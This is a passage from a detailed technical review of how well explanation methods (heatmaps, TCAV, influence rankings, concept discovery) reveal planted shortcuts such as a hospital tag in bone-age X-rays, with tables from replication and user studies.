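Jennah and colleagues count three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. By their rule, a result replicates only if it is significant in all five networks. The middle-depth result for distance to a rhythm change was not significant in the original network, so it should count as inconclusive, leaving two replications. If each network's sign were a coin flip, all five would agree in about one of every 16 combinations, so two replications out of nine are only modest evidence of a stable effect.

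The reversals occurred even though the original network's results were statistically significant. Repeating the CAV 200 times measures how much the score depends on the examples, but all 200 repetitions use the same network. The score for irregular timing, a defining feature of fibrillation, also changed sign between depths within the original network.

This is one case study in a minor journal, with one small network design and one dataset, so it can't show how common such reversals are. It also doesn't establish whether the scores were wrong, because two networks trained from different seeds may use a concept differently, and a faithful method should then give them different scores. Checking this would require editing the heartbeats in the recordings and measuring how each network responds. An engineer deciding about one network needs a correct score for that network, but a researcher making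 a claim about a whole design also needs the score to hold for other seeds.

### Testing rankings of training points

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) applies three tests to training-point rankings. A ranking passes the randomization test if it changes when the network's weights are randomized. Rankings by pixel similarity or shared words automatically fail because they don't use the network. A ranking passes the same-class test if the top-ranked training example belongs to the same class as the test example. For the subclass test, the researchers merged classes into larger ones before training, then checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example.

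The cosine similarity between loss gradients did best overall, and the paper recommends it. Several scores based on plain inner products did badly because they favour training examples with large gradients.

The same-class test mainly measures whether a person would find the ranking plausible. Deleting a training example from another class can change a prediction more than deleting any example from the same class, and a faithful ranking should then put that example first. The labels also help gradient methods pass the test. In the final layer, the inner product of two gradients equals the inner product of the activations times the inner product of the errors, where each error is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Suppose an untrained bone-age network gives each of its five classes a probability of 0.2. The inner product of the errors is 0.8 for two X-rays from the same class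 and −0.2 for two from different classes. ReLU activations never have a negative inner product, so the final layer's gradients rank X-rays from the same class first without any training.

The subclass test is harder to pass this way, because the training labels don't distinguish the subclasses. But even a pass would not reveal the hospital tag, because the tagged training X-rays all come from the same class.

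Rankings can also change when the network's weights change but its behaviour doesn't. Doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves the output of a ReLU network the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* uses changes of this kind to test decisions based on gradients, such as which weights to remove. The same changes affect GradDot, the inner product of the training and test gradients. Suppose X-ray A scores 3 from the first layer and 1 from the second, while B scores 1 and 2, so A ranks higher with 4 to B's 3. After the change, the first layer's contributions shrink to a quarter and the second layer's grow fourfold, so B ranks higher with 8.25 to A's 4.75. The exact influence formula avoids this if training had no penalty on large weights, because the Hessian changes in a way that cancels the effect. Damping doesn't change with the scale of the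 weights, so the damped scores that researchers use for large networks can depend on that scale.

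## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A randomization test can show that an explanation depends on a network's weights, but not that the explanation is correct. If researchers plant a shortcut and confirm that the network relies on it, they know roughly what a correct explanation should show. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions this way.

### Networks with a known fault

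The experiments used the tagged hand X-rays, knee X-rays that a network grades from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, one class of training images carried a shortcut: the "MGH" tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

A network doesn't have to use a shortcut just because the training data contain one, so they measured each network's reliance. Their spurious score is the probability that adding the shortcut to an image changes the prediction to the shortcut's class:

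$$P\big(f(x_{\text{shortcut}}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $c$ is the class that carried the shortcut in training, $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for an image without the shortcut, and $x_{\text{shortcut}}$ is the same image with it added. Suppose a network puts 160 untagged X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 144 of these predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

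Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as shortcut networks. Clean networks had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. A network that follows the tag half the time belongs to neither group, so the experiments don't show how well any method detects partial reliance.

The researchers then made three comparisons for each method:

| Situation | Explanations compared | What high similarity means |
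|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | A shortcut network's explanation of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal explanation that contains only the shortcut | The method finds the shortcut |
| Unknown shortcut | A shortcut network's and a clean network's explanations of images without the shortcut | The fault stays hidden |
| False alarm | A shortcut network's and a clean network's explanations of images with the shortcut | The method may blame a shortcut that the network ignores |

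### Heatmaps that highlight an unused tag

For heatmaps, they measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. They treated SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results for the tagged hand X-rays. The last row compares a clean network's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for a shortcut network.

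| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation scored highest at finding the known tag (0.81), but it also had the highest false-alarm score (0.68). Both results fit its failure in the randomization tests, since a method that outlines white letters whatever the network has learned will highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it.

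The first and last rows can be compared directly, because both measure how closely a heatmap resembles one that shows only the tag. If the heatmaps reflected the network's reliance on the tag, the values in the first row would be much higher than those in the last. For the hand X-rays, the difference is 0.09 for the gradient, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation, so by this rough measure the last two did about equally well. For the dog photographs, the largest difference is only 0.07, and the gradient's heatmaps resembled the tag-only heatmap slightly more for clean networks (0.76) than for shortcut networks (0.71). A heatmap that highlights the tag on a dog photograph is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses the tag.

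Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the second row is hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity is weak by their own scale, so the heatmaps of shortcut and clean networks looked different even on untagged X-rays. They don't compare two clean networks trained from different seeds. If the gradient maps of two such networks also have a similarity of about 0.37, that value gives no information about the tag. In any case, an engineer who receives a single network has no clean network to compare it with.

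The heatmaps apparently failed on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Similarity to the ideal was 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays and never above 0.35 in the other tasks. However, another table, in an appendix to the paper, uses an undefined abbreviation but seems to report the same comparison for the hand X-rays. Its figures for the tag are fairly close to the main ones, but those for blur are 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the result for blur needs replication.

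### Concepts tested by name

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, two forearm bones and the wrist. The researchers used these regions and the shortcuts as concepts and trained 100 CAVs for each. They compared the resulting scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

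TCAV detected the network's reliance on the tag or the stripes when that shortcut was the concept tested. It missed the blur even when blur was the concept tested. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, because it showed no sign that clean networks relied on the shortcuts.

With only the six medical concepts, the test could not distinguish a shortcut network from a clean one. A larger sample might still have revealed a small difference in the scores.

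ACE builds its own concepts from image segments, so users do not have to name the shortcut. But when Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on images with each shortcut, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. ACE would therefore often have no "hospital tag" concept to rank.

### Rankings that need a tagged test image

Influence functions are unreliable for deep networks, so the researchers computed influence in a simpler model of each network. They collected the network's activations from all layers, compressed them to 1,000 numbers by random projection, and trained a logistic regression on these to imitate the network's outputs. The regression's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's, but the two models could still depend on different training images.

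For test images with the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images also had the shortcut when the model relied on it. This was true for the tag, the stripes and the blur, although TCAV had missed the blur and, according to the main figures, so had the heatmaps. But every tagged training X-ray is also a pre-puberty X-ray, so the increase doesn't establish whether those X-rays ranked highly because of the tag or the bones.

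This result comes from a version of the same-class test, which measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. Here that share rose when the network was faulty, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure could give "illusory confidence" in a network that relies on a shortcut. The ranking also helps only if the engineer starts from a tagged test image.

### Putting the methods on one scale

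These experiments can't show which method is best, because their measures (SSIM, a significance test and a share of training images) have no common scale. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* and proposed a measure that works for any kind of explanation. They train a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a shortcut network or a clean one. The method's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks it has not seen, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

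The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from each kind of network, an ideal classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{shortcut}}, E_{\text{clean}})$$

$E_{\text{shortcut}}$ and $E_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how different they are. If the distributions are identical, the divergence is 0 and the classifier's loss is one bit, the same as for random guessing. If they never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

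The researchers trained networks to recognise shapes in two sets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcut was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over the whole image. For each shortcut, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images.

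They chose integrated gradients for heatmaps, TracIn for training-point ranking, and Concept Model Extraction (CME), which reads concept labels from a network's activations. These are the accuracies:

| Images and shortcut | Integrated gradients | TracIn | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
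| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

TracIn did best for every shortcut on dSprites, and heatmaps for every shortcut on 3dshapes. CME was last except for noise on dSprites, where it slightly beat the heatmaps. All the methods did better than guessing, so their explanations contained information about the shortcut.

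The ranking of the methods doesn't apply to the ones Adebayo and colleagues tested. TracIn and influence functions estimate different quantities. CME and TCAV differ even more, because CME reports only whether a network encodes a concept, while TCAV measures whether the class score responds to it. CME also gives the classifier only a few concept labels, which is less information than a whole heatmap.

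#### The dispute over random heatmaps

To test their measure, Cardozo and colleagues also made artificial explanations of known quality. Their ideal heatmap put all its weight on the stripe for a shortcut network that used it, and on the shape for a clean network. The classifier's accuracy fell as the heatmaps got worse, as it should for a good measure. It was 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps, 0.70 after the researchers added noise to them, and 0.51 for heatmaps of pure noise.

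SSIM barely distinguished ideal heatmaps from noise. In the comparison for a known shortcut, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.00 and pure noise scored 0.97. Two noise heatmaps had a similarity of 0.996. But Adebayo and colleagues had measured less than 0.0003 between two random images, so the two groups probably computed SSIM differently. A mismatch of scale could explain the gap. SSIM ignores variation that is tiny compared with the largest possible pixel value. If the software is set for values up to 255 and the heatmaps contain random values between 0 and 1, any two of them will score about 0.997. This part of the criticism may therefore apply only to Cardozo and colleagues' version of SSIM. The objection that the measures have no common scale doesn't depend on these SSIM scores.

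### How both results can hold

The two papers' conclusions differ less than their titles suggest, because a classifier can use differences that people can't see. One title states that post hoc explanations "may be ineffective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the other states that some "may be effective".

Suppose the average brightness of a heatmap's pixels is 0.30 for clean networks and 0.31 for shortcut networks, and each pixel varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. A person would see no difference. Classifying a network by whether one pixel is above or below 0.305 is right 54 percent of the time. But if 1,000 pixels vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.0016, and the same threshold is right 99.9 percent of the time. However, someone has to know where to put the threshold and which side indicates a shortcut.

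The classifier learned this from 140 labelled networks. For each shortcut, it was trained and tested on networks with that same shortcut, so it had already seen the shortcut before the test. An engineer could build such a classifier for the hospital tag only if she had already thought of the tag and trained many networks with and without it. But if she had already thought of the tag, she could add it to some X-rays and see whether the predictions change. The main experiments don't show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise networks that rely on stripes, which would be more useful for her to know.

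High accuracy also doesn't mean that an explanation is faithful. For images that lack the shortcut and belong to classes that never carried it, the ideal heatmap should be the same for both kinds of network, because both should rely on the shape. The classifier's accuracy on these ideal heatmaps was indeed 0.49. On the real heatmaps for 3dshapes, it was between 0.98 and 1.00, so the classifier must have found differences that the ideal heatmaps don't contain. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut can change how a network processes unrelated classes. Some of the differences may therefore reflect real changes in processing, but a method that displayed some of the network's weights as a picture might also score well without explaining anything.

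The results do support comparing many explanations at once, which people are bad at. Adebayo and colleagues measured what a heatmap or score shows directly, and their user study tested how people interpreted it. Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information a trained classifier could extract from explanations. An explanation can contain evidence of a fault and still be of little use to an engineer who doesn't know what that evidence looks like.

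### Concepts that occur together

TCAV's good record on false alarms may not hold for other sets of images. In experiments on skin images, Rane and colleagues found that CAVs gave considerable importance to an artefact that was absent from the network's training data. They argue that this happens because concepts are tested one at a time but often occur together in the images an analyst uses for the audit.

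Suppose a layer encodes only the hospital tag, and tagged X-rays in the audit tend to have dark backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.6. Tested alone, "dark background" explains 36 percent of the variation in the layer (0.6 squared), although the layer doesn't encode it. Once the analyst accounts for the tag, "dark background" explains no additional variation.

Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), uses the same principle for many concepts. It finds the combination of concepts and the direction in activation space that vary together most strongly, removes them, and repeats the search on what remains. Within each combination, it orders the concepts by weight and gives each one credit only for the variation that the concepts before it don't explain:

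$$\text{credit}_k = R^2(c_1, \dots, c_k) - R^2(c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

$R^2$ is the share of variation that a set of concepts explains. ICON treats the class label as another concept, so little of the variation is attributed to a concept that merely accompanies the class. ICON also reports the share of the layer's variation that no concept explains.

In one experiment, researchers planted a microscope artefact in 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images and trained ten networks. As the networks relied more on the artefact, its share of the importance in the class scores rose from about 0 to 43 percent. Both a clean network and a shortcut network encoded the artefact in their early layers, but only the shortcut network still encoded it in the last few layers. Following a concept through the layers helps separate concepts that a network encodes from those that reach its output.

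They also ran a simulation with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the networks' activations. They measured each concept's true importance by changing that concept in the simulated images and recording the effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's average error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative at each. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant ones according to linear classifiers increased to 8 to 12 times its earlier level, while ICON's estimate hardly changed. The simulation defined true importance as a share of a layer's variation, which is also what ICON estimates, so the comparison favors ICON over CAVs.

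When two concepts overlap, ICON by convention credits the shared part to the one with the larger weight, even if the network uses the other one. ICON also can't separate the tag from the class if every pre-puberty X-ray in the audit has a tag and no other X-ray does, so the engineer would need some tagged X-rays from other classes. She would also have to include "hospital tag" in the list of concepts. A large unexplained share can be a sign that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't show which concepts are missing, and it can also occur because the network encodes some concepts nonlinearly.

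*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested whether concept scores follow gradual changes in a network's reliance on a shortcut. It planted the shortcut at 11 rates, from 0 to 100 percent, and measured each network's reliance by the gap between its accuracy on images without the shortcut and on images with the shortcut at the training rate. As reliance grows, the scores for real concepts should fall. Scores from three versions of the post hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces the end of a network with a simple classifier that uses concept scores, did not follow the gap reliably across two datasets. Scores from the paper's own method did, though 11 networks per dataset is a small sample for a correlation.

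### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Several methods try to find unknown shortcuts by comparing explanations across a whole dataset. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. If a network recognises some pre-puberty X-rays by their bones and others by their tags, the heatmaps should form two groups. The engineer then has to inspect a few groups instead of thousands of X-rays.

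In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets, most with a shortcut they had planted or strengthened. The shortcuts included background brightness, the opacity of a watermark on a face, and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals. SpRAy gave no usable groups for four of the nine versions, including both versions where the shortcut was a person's gender in photographs of blond and non-blond people. Some of the other results took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced them.

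The test was deliberately hard. Most of the datasets had only 800 training images, and only 8 of those images had the rarest combination of class and shortcut. Such a small group of heatmaps is difficult to find, but real medical datasets can be just as small and unbalanced.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses statistics instead of grouping. It divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance in the heatmaps, and compares the rankings of three networks over the whole dataset with a permutation test. The method could detect small differences like those Cardozo and colleagues' classifier used, and it shows where they are. But it needs other networks for comparison and works best for shortcuts in a fixed position, such as a tag in a corner.

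Combining training-point ranking with pixel attribution can also narrow the search for a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* scores a training image by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's, then maps that score onto the training image's pixels, as Koh and Liang did with influence. The resulting heatmap depends on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, it was brightest on the person when the test image showed a person and on the dog when it showed a dog. The paper reports that these maps revealed planted patches that ordinary attribution missed.

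### Repair as a test of a CAV

If removing a CAV's direction from a network makes it stop using a shortcut, that is stronger evidence than a TCAV score that the direction matters, because it measures a change in the predictions. Delzer and Bender tried two such repairs. The projection method, P-ClArC, replaces the part of each activation that lies along the CAV with the average for images without the shortcut:

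$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar a_{\text{without}})\big)$$

With $v = (1, 0)$ and an average of (0.5, 1), an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0.5, 2). The second number stays the same, and the first no longer shows whether the image has the shortcut. The other repair, RR-ClArC, trains the network further and penalizes its sensitivity to the CAV, as the timestamp repair by Pahde and colleagues does.

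Both repairs need labels marking which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used either the true labels or labels from SpRAy. They measured accuracy separately for each class with and without the shortcut and averaged the four results, so a network that relies only on the shortcut scores about 50 percent. In the datasets marked "98/2", the shortcut agreed with the class in 98 percent of the images. In those marked "one class", the shortcut was rare in one class and appeared in half the images of the other.

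| Dataset and shortcut | No repair | Projection, true labels | Projection, SpRAy | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (98/2) | 51.1% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, background brightness (one class) | 68.1% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiling faces, watermark (98/2) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Tissue, hospital colour (one class) | 75.4% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
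| Ovarian follicles, size (natural shortcut) | 72.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

With true labels, the repairs helped in nine of these ten cases, so the CAVs captured at least part of what the networks used. The gains were usually smaller with SpRAy's labels, and for the follicles the network did worse with the penalty than with no repair. Some differences are probably due to chance, because Delzer and Bender trained one network per dataset version and the planted datasets had only two validation images for each rare combination, far too few to choose the best settings reliably.

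A repair without CAVs, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did best in six of the nine versions. It alters each image until the network changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data. The method reached 94.5 percent on the first set of squares. However, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method had information that the others lacked. Bender also helped to develop the method. For the tagged X-rays, it might produce an image with the bones unchanged and a tag in the corner, and a radiologist would recognise the network's mistake without being told to look for tags.

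## Studies with human users

The engineer who receives the bone-age network has to interpret its explanations herself, so even an accurate one may not help her. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a complete list of a network's parameters, which is a perfectly faithful explanation that no person could use to predict what the network will do.

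People can also misread a simple explanation. Suppose a caption covers 2 percent of an image and its pixels average 10 units of credit, while the remaining pixels average 0.5. For every 100 pixels in the image, the caption's 2 pixels have a total credit of 20 and the other 98 have 49. But the caption is 20 times as bright on the heatmap, so many people would conclude that it mattered more.

### What a user study has to control

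People can learn a lot about a network by looking at its predictions, so a study needs a control group that sees the predictions without explanations. Colin and colleagues added a second control group, who saw a map of eye-catching regions computed without the network. If explanations help only because an extra picture makes people pay closer attention, this group should improve too. They also hid the explanations during the test, because a heatmap that encoded the prediction would let people copy the answer without understanding the network.

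The task given to participants also needs a known correct answer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure satisfaction, so a convincing heatmap of a faulty network could score well.

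*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants from 21 countries to name the object a heatmap pointed to, without showing them the text prompt behind it. *ConEx* (2026) asked people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. Both tasks have right answers, but they test whether people recognise what an explanation shows, not whether it reflects how the network made its decision. For example, a heatmap can point clearly to a dog even if the network based its decision on the grass.

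Finally, researchers shouldn't tell participants what to look for, such as a hospital tag, because working that out is the hardest part of the engineer's job.

### Recommending a network for deployment

Adebayo and colleagues tested all three kinds of explanation on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, a ranking of training images by influence, or predictions alone. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

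| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV users who were warned rejected the shortcut networks. No group rejected them without a warning, which agrees with the researchers' measurements on the explanations themselves.

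The warning lowered TCAV users' median rating by one point for the clean networks as well as the shortcut networks, so the gap between the two stayed at one point. SmoothGrad users had the same gap, with or without a warning. By this rough measure, heatmaps helped people tell the networks apart about as well as TCAV did, but TCAV users were more willing to give low ratings. The warning alone doesn't explain their low rating of the shortcut networks, because people who had a warning but no explanation gave those networks a 4.

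That control group also rated the shortcut networks higher than the clean ones, which is a reason not to rely on differences of one point. One person's answer can move the median on a five-point scale by a full point. If 13 of 25 people choose 3 and the other 12 choose 4, the median is 3, but it becomes 4 if one person switches from 3 to 4.

Participants who saw training points ranked by influence gave a median rating of 3 in every condition. Judging by these medians, the rankings didn't help them tell good networks from bad ones. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the rankings were less willing to recommend a clean network than those who saw only predictions.

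A participant's recommendation may not show whether they noticed the shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), whose main experiment is described below, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have seen the shortcut and decided it didn't matter.

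### What people read from heatmaps

Kim and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a heatmap can show which of two things a network uses. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in another it was a random word. To find out what each network used, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions.

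Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then viewed sets of four pictures with heatmaps from either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales. They identified the more important one only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab network trained with correct captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the picture. The two heatmap methods never both conveyed the right answer in the same case.

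TCAV scores matched the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions, but Kim and colleagues didn't show those scores to any participants. The survey *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) nevertheless says that people given TCAV scores almost always chose correctly. People probably would have done well, since they would only have had to compare two numbers.

The experiment by Colin and colleagues is more favourable to heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks, with about 30 people in each group. Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, predicted its output for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with more examples. The researchers used three tasks:

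- One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its predictions in the study were wrong, so people who simply named the animal would score 50 percent.
- Another network separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- The last network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the predictions shown were wrong.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over seeing no explanation.

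| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map computed without the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| GradCAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 75%* | 83% | 55% |

Heatmaps therefore helped people discover a background shortcut they had not been told about, which is the best evidence in these studies that an explanation can reveal something unknown. But the participants saw only two classes and a handful of pictures, and the shortcut was large and visible. An engineer would find it much harder to discover a shortcut such as a tag that appears on only some of thousands of X-rays.

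The best method also depended on the task. GradCAM's coarse maps worked best on the background task, perhaps because people only had to see whether the bright area was on the animal. On the leaves task, GradCAM and integrated gradients did almost equally well, though only the result for integrated gradients was statistically significant.

No heatmap helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heatmaps show only where to look, so highlighted ears could matter for their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, the correlation covers only three tasks, and the foxes differ from the leaves and the huskies in other ways that could explain the failure.

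In the same study, heatmaps that did better on the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, were no more useful to users and may even have been slightly less useful. This could mean that faithfulness matters little to users, or that the test measures faithfulness badly because deleting pixels produces unrealistic images.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reprints this experiment, repeats the conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The map computed without the network did lower accuracy on two of the tasks but slightly raised it on the leaves task.

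### Training images as explanations

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with training images. They showed people a picture, the label that ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The study recruited 320 people through Prolific, half to judge labels for ImageNet photographs and half to judge labels for dog breeds.

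| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. The heatmap that ignores the classifier came from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture. This heatmap was about as useful as GradCAM, so GradCAM's information about the network seems to have added little.

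Showing people the nearest training images gave the best result on ImageNet, significantly better than GradCAM, but one of the worst on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues explain that people can easily see, for example, that a bird lacks the colours of the lorikeets in the training set. Most people can't tell two similar dog breeds apart, so they accept a wrong label when shown three pictures of a breed close to the right one.

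The mix of pictures also affects the result. About a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were wrong because the researchers had altered the pictures to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, which is higher than any group scored on the dogs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match the original dog data, the result for nearest images reversed. People who saw them reached 82.9 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for the network's confidence alone. The other groups did worse than the network alone.

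An explanation can change people's accuracy without making them better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80 percent of correct labels and 50 percent of wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 10 points. If a third of the labels are correct, their accuracy falls from 60 to 57 percent, but if 80 percent are correct, it rises from 74 to 80 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people accept labels more often, so part of the apparent benefit or harm may come from this increased acceptance.

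*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured this kind of persuasion directly, though with text, bar charts and highlights. Among people without AI experience, text explanations produced trust in 76.7 percent of cases when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. The figures for people with experience were 51.1 and 36.9 percent, which suggests that this group was somewhat better at resisting bad advice. But bar charts produced trust among experienced users slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59.0 percent) than when it was right (53.0 percent).

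Experts also did better with nearest images than with GradCAM on ImageNet. Six researchers who saw nearest images averaged 76.7 percent, and five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.0 percent, although 11 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

None of this shows that influence rankings help people. The nearest images had similar activations to the test picture, but they may not have influenced the prediction. They may also have helped by teaching people what a lorikeet looks like, even though every participant had already seen three random examples of the class. The task also measures whether people spot a wrong label, not whether they spot a wrong reason for a correct one. If the bone-age network recognises a pre-puberty X-ray by its tag, accepting the label counts as correct.

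More recent studies have mostly tested explanations that show the nearest examples. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment on loan applications in which separate groups saw no AI output, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation, which was either the three most similar applicants or one of several other types. The two control groups let researchers separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces human participants with AI models, each prompted to act as a person who sees a prediction and its two nearest training examples. This would make studies much cheaper, but researchers would still need human results to check whether the models make the same mistakes as people.

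### Concepts that people have to interpret

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could find the features a network relied on. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and the shape of the body blocks were also related to the class, while background and posture were not. They changed one attribute at a time and measured the network's output to confirm which attributes it used.

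They recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific and kept 192 after checking their written answers. Each participant rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, using one of these displays:

- The control group saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by class score, with no explanation.
- Another group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered to raise or lower the class score.
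- The last group saw automatically discovered concepts. Each one was a row of five pictures with the matching regions highlighted, and the concepts came from a matrix factorization of the network's activations.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
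| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

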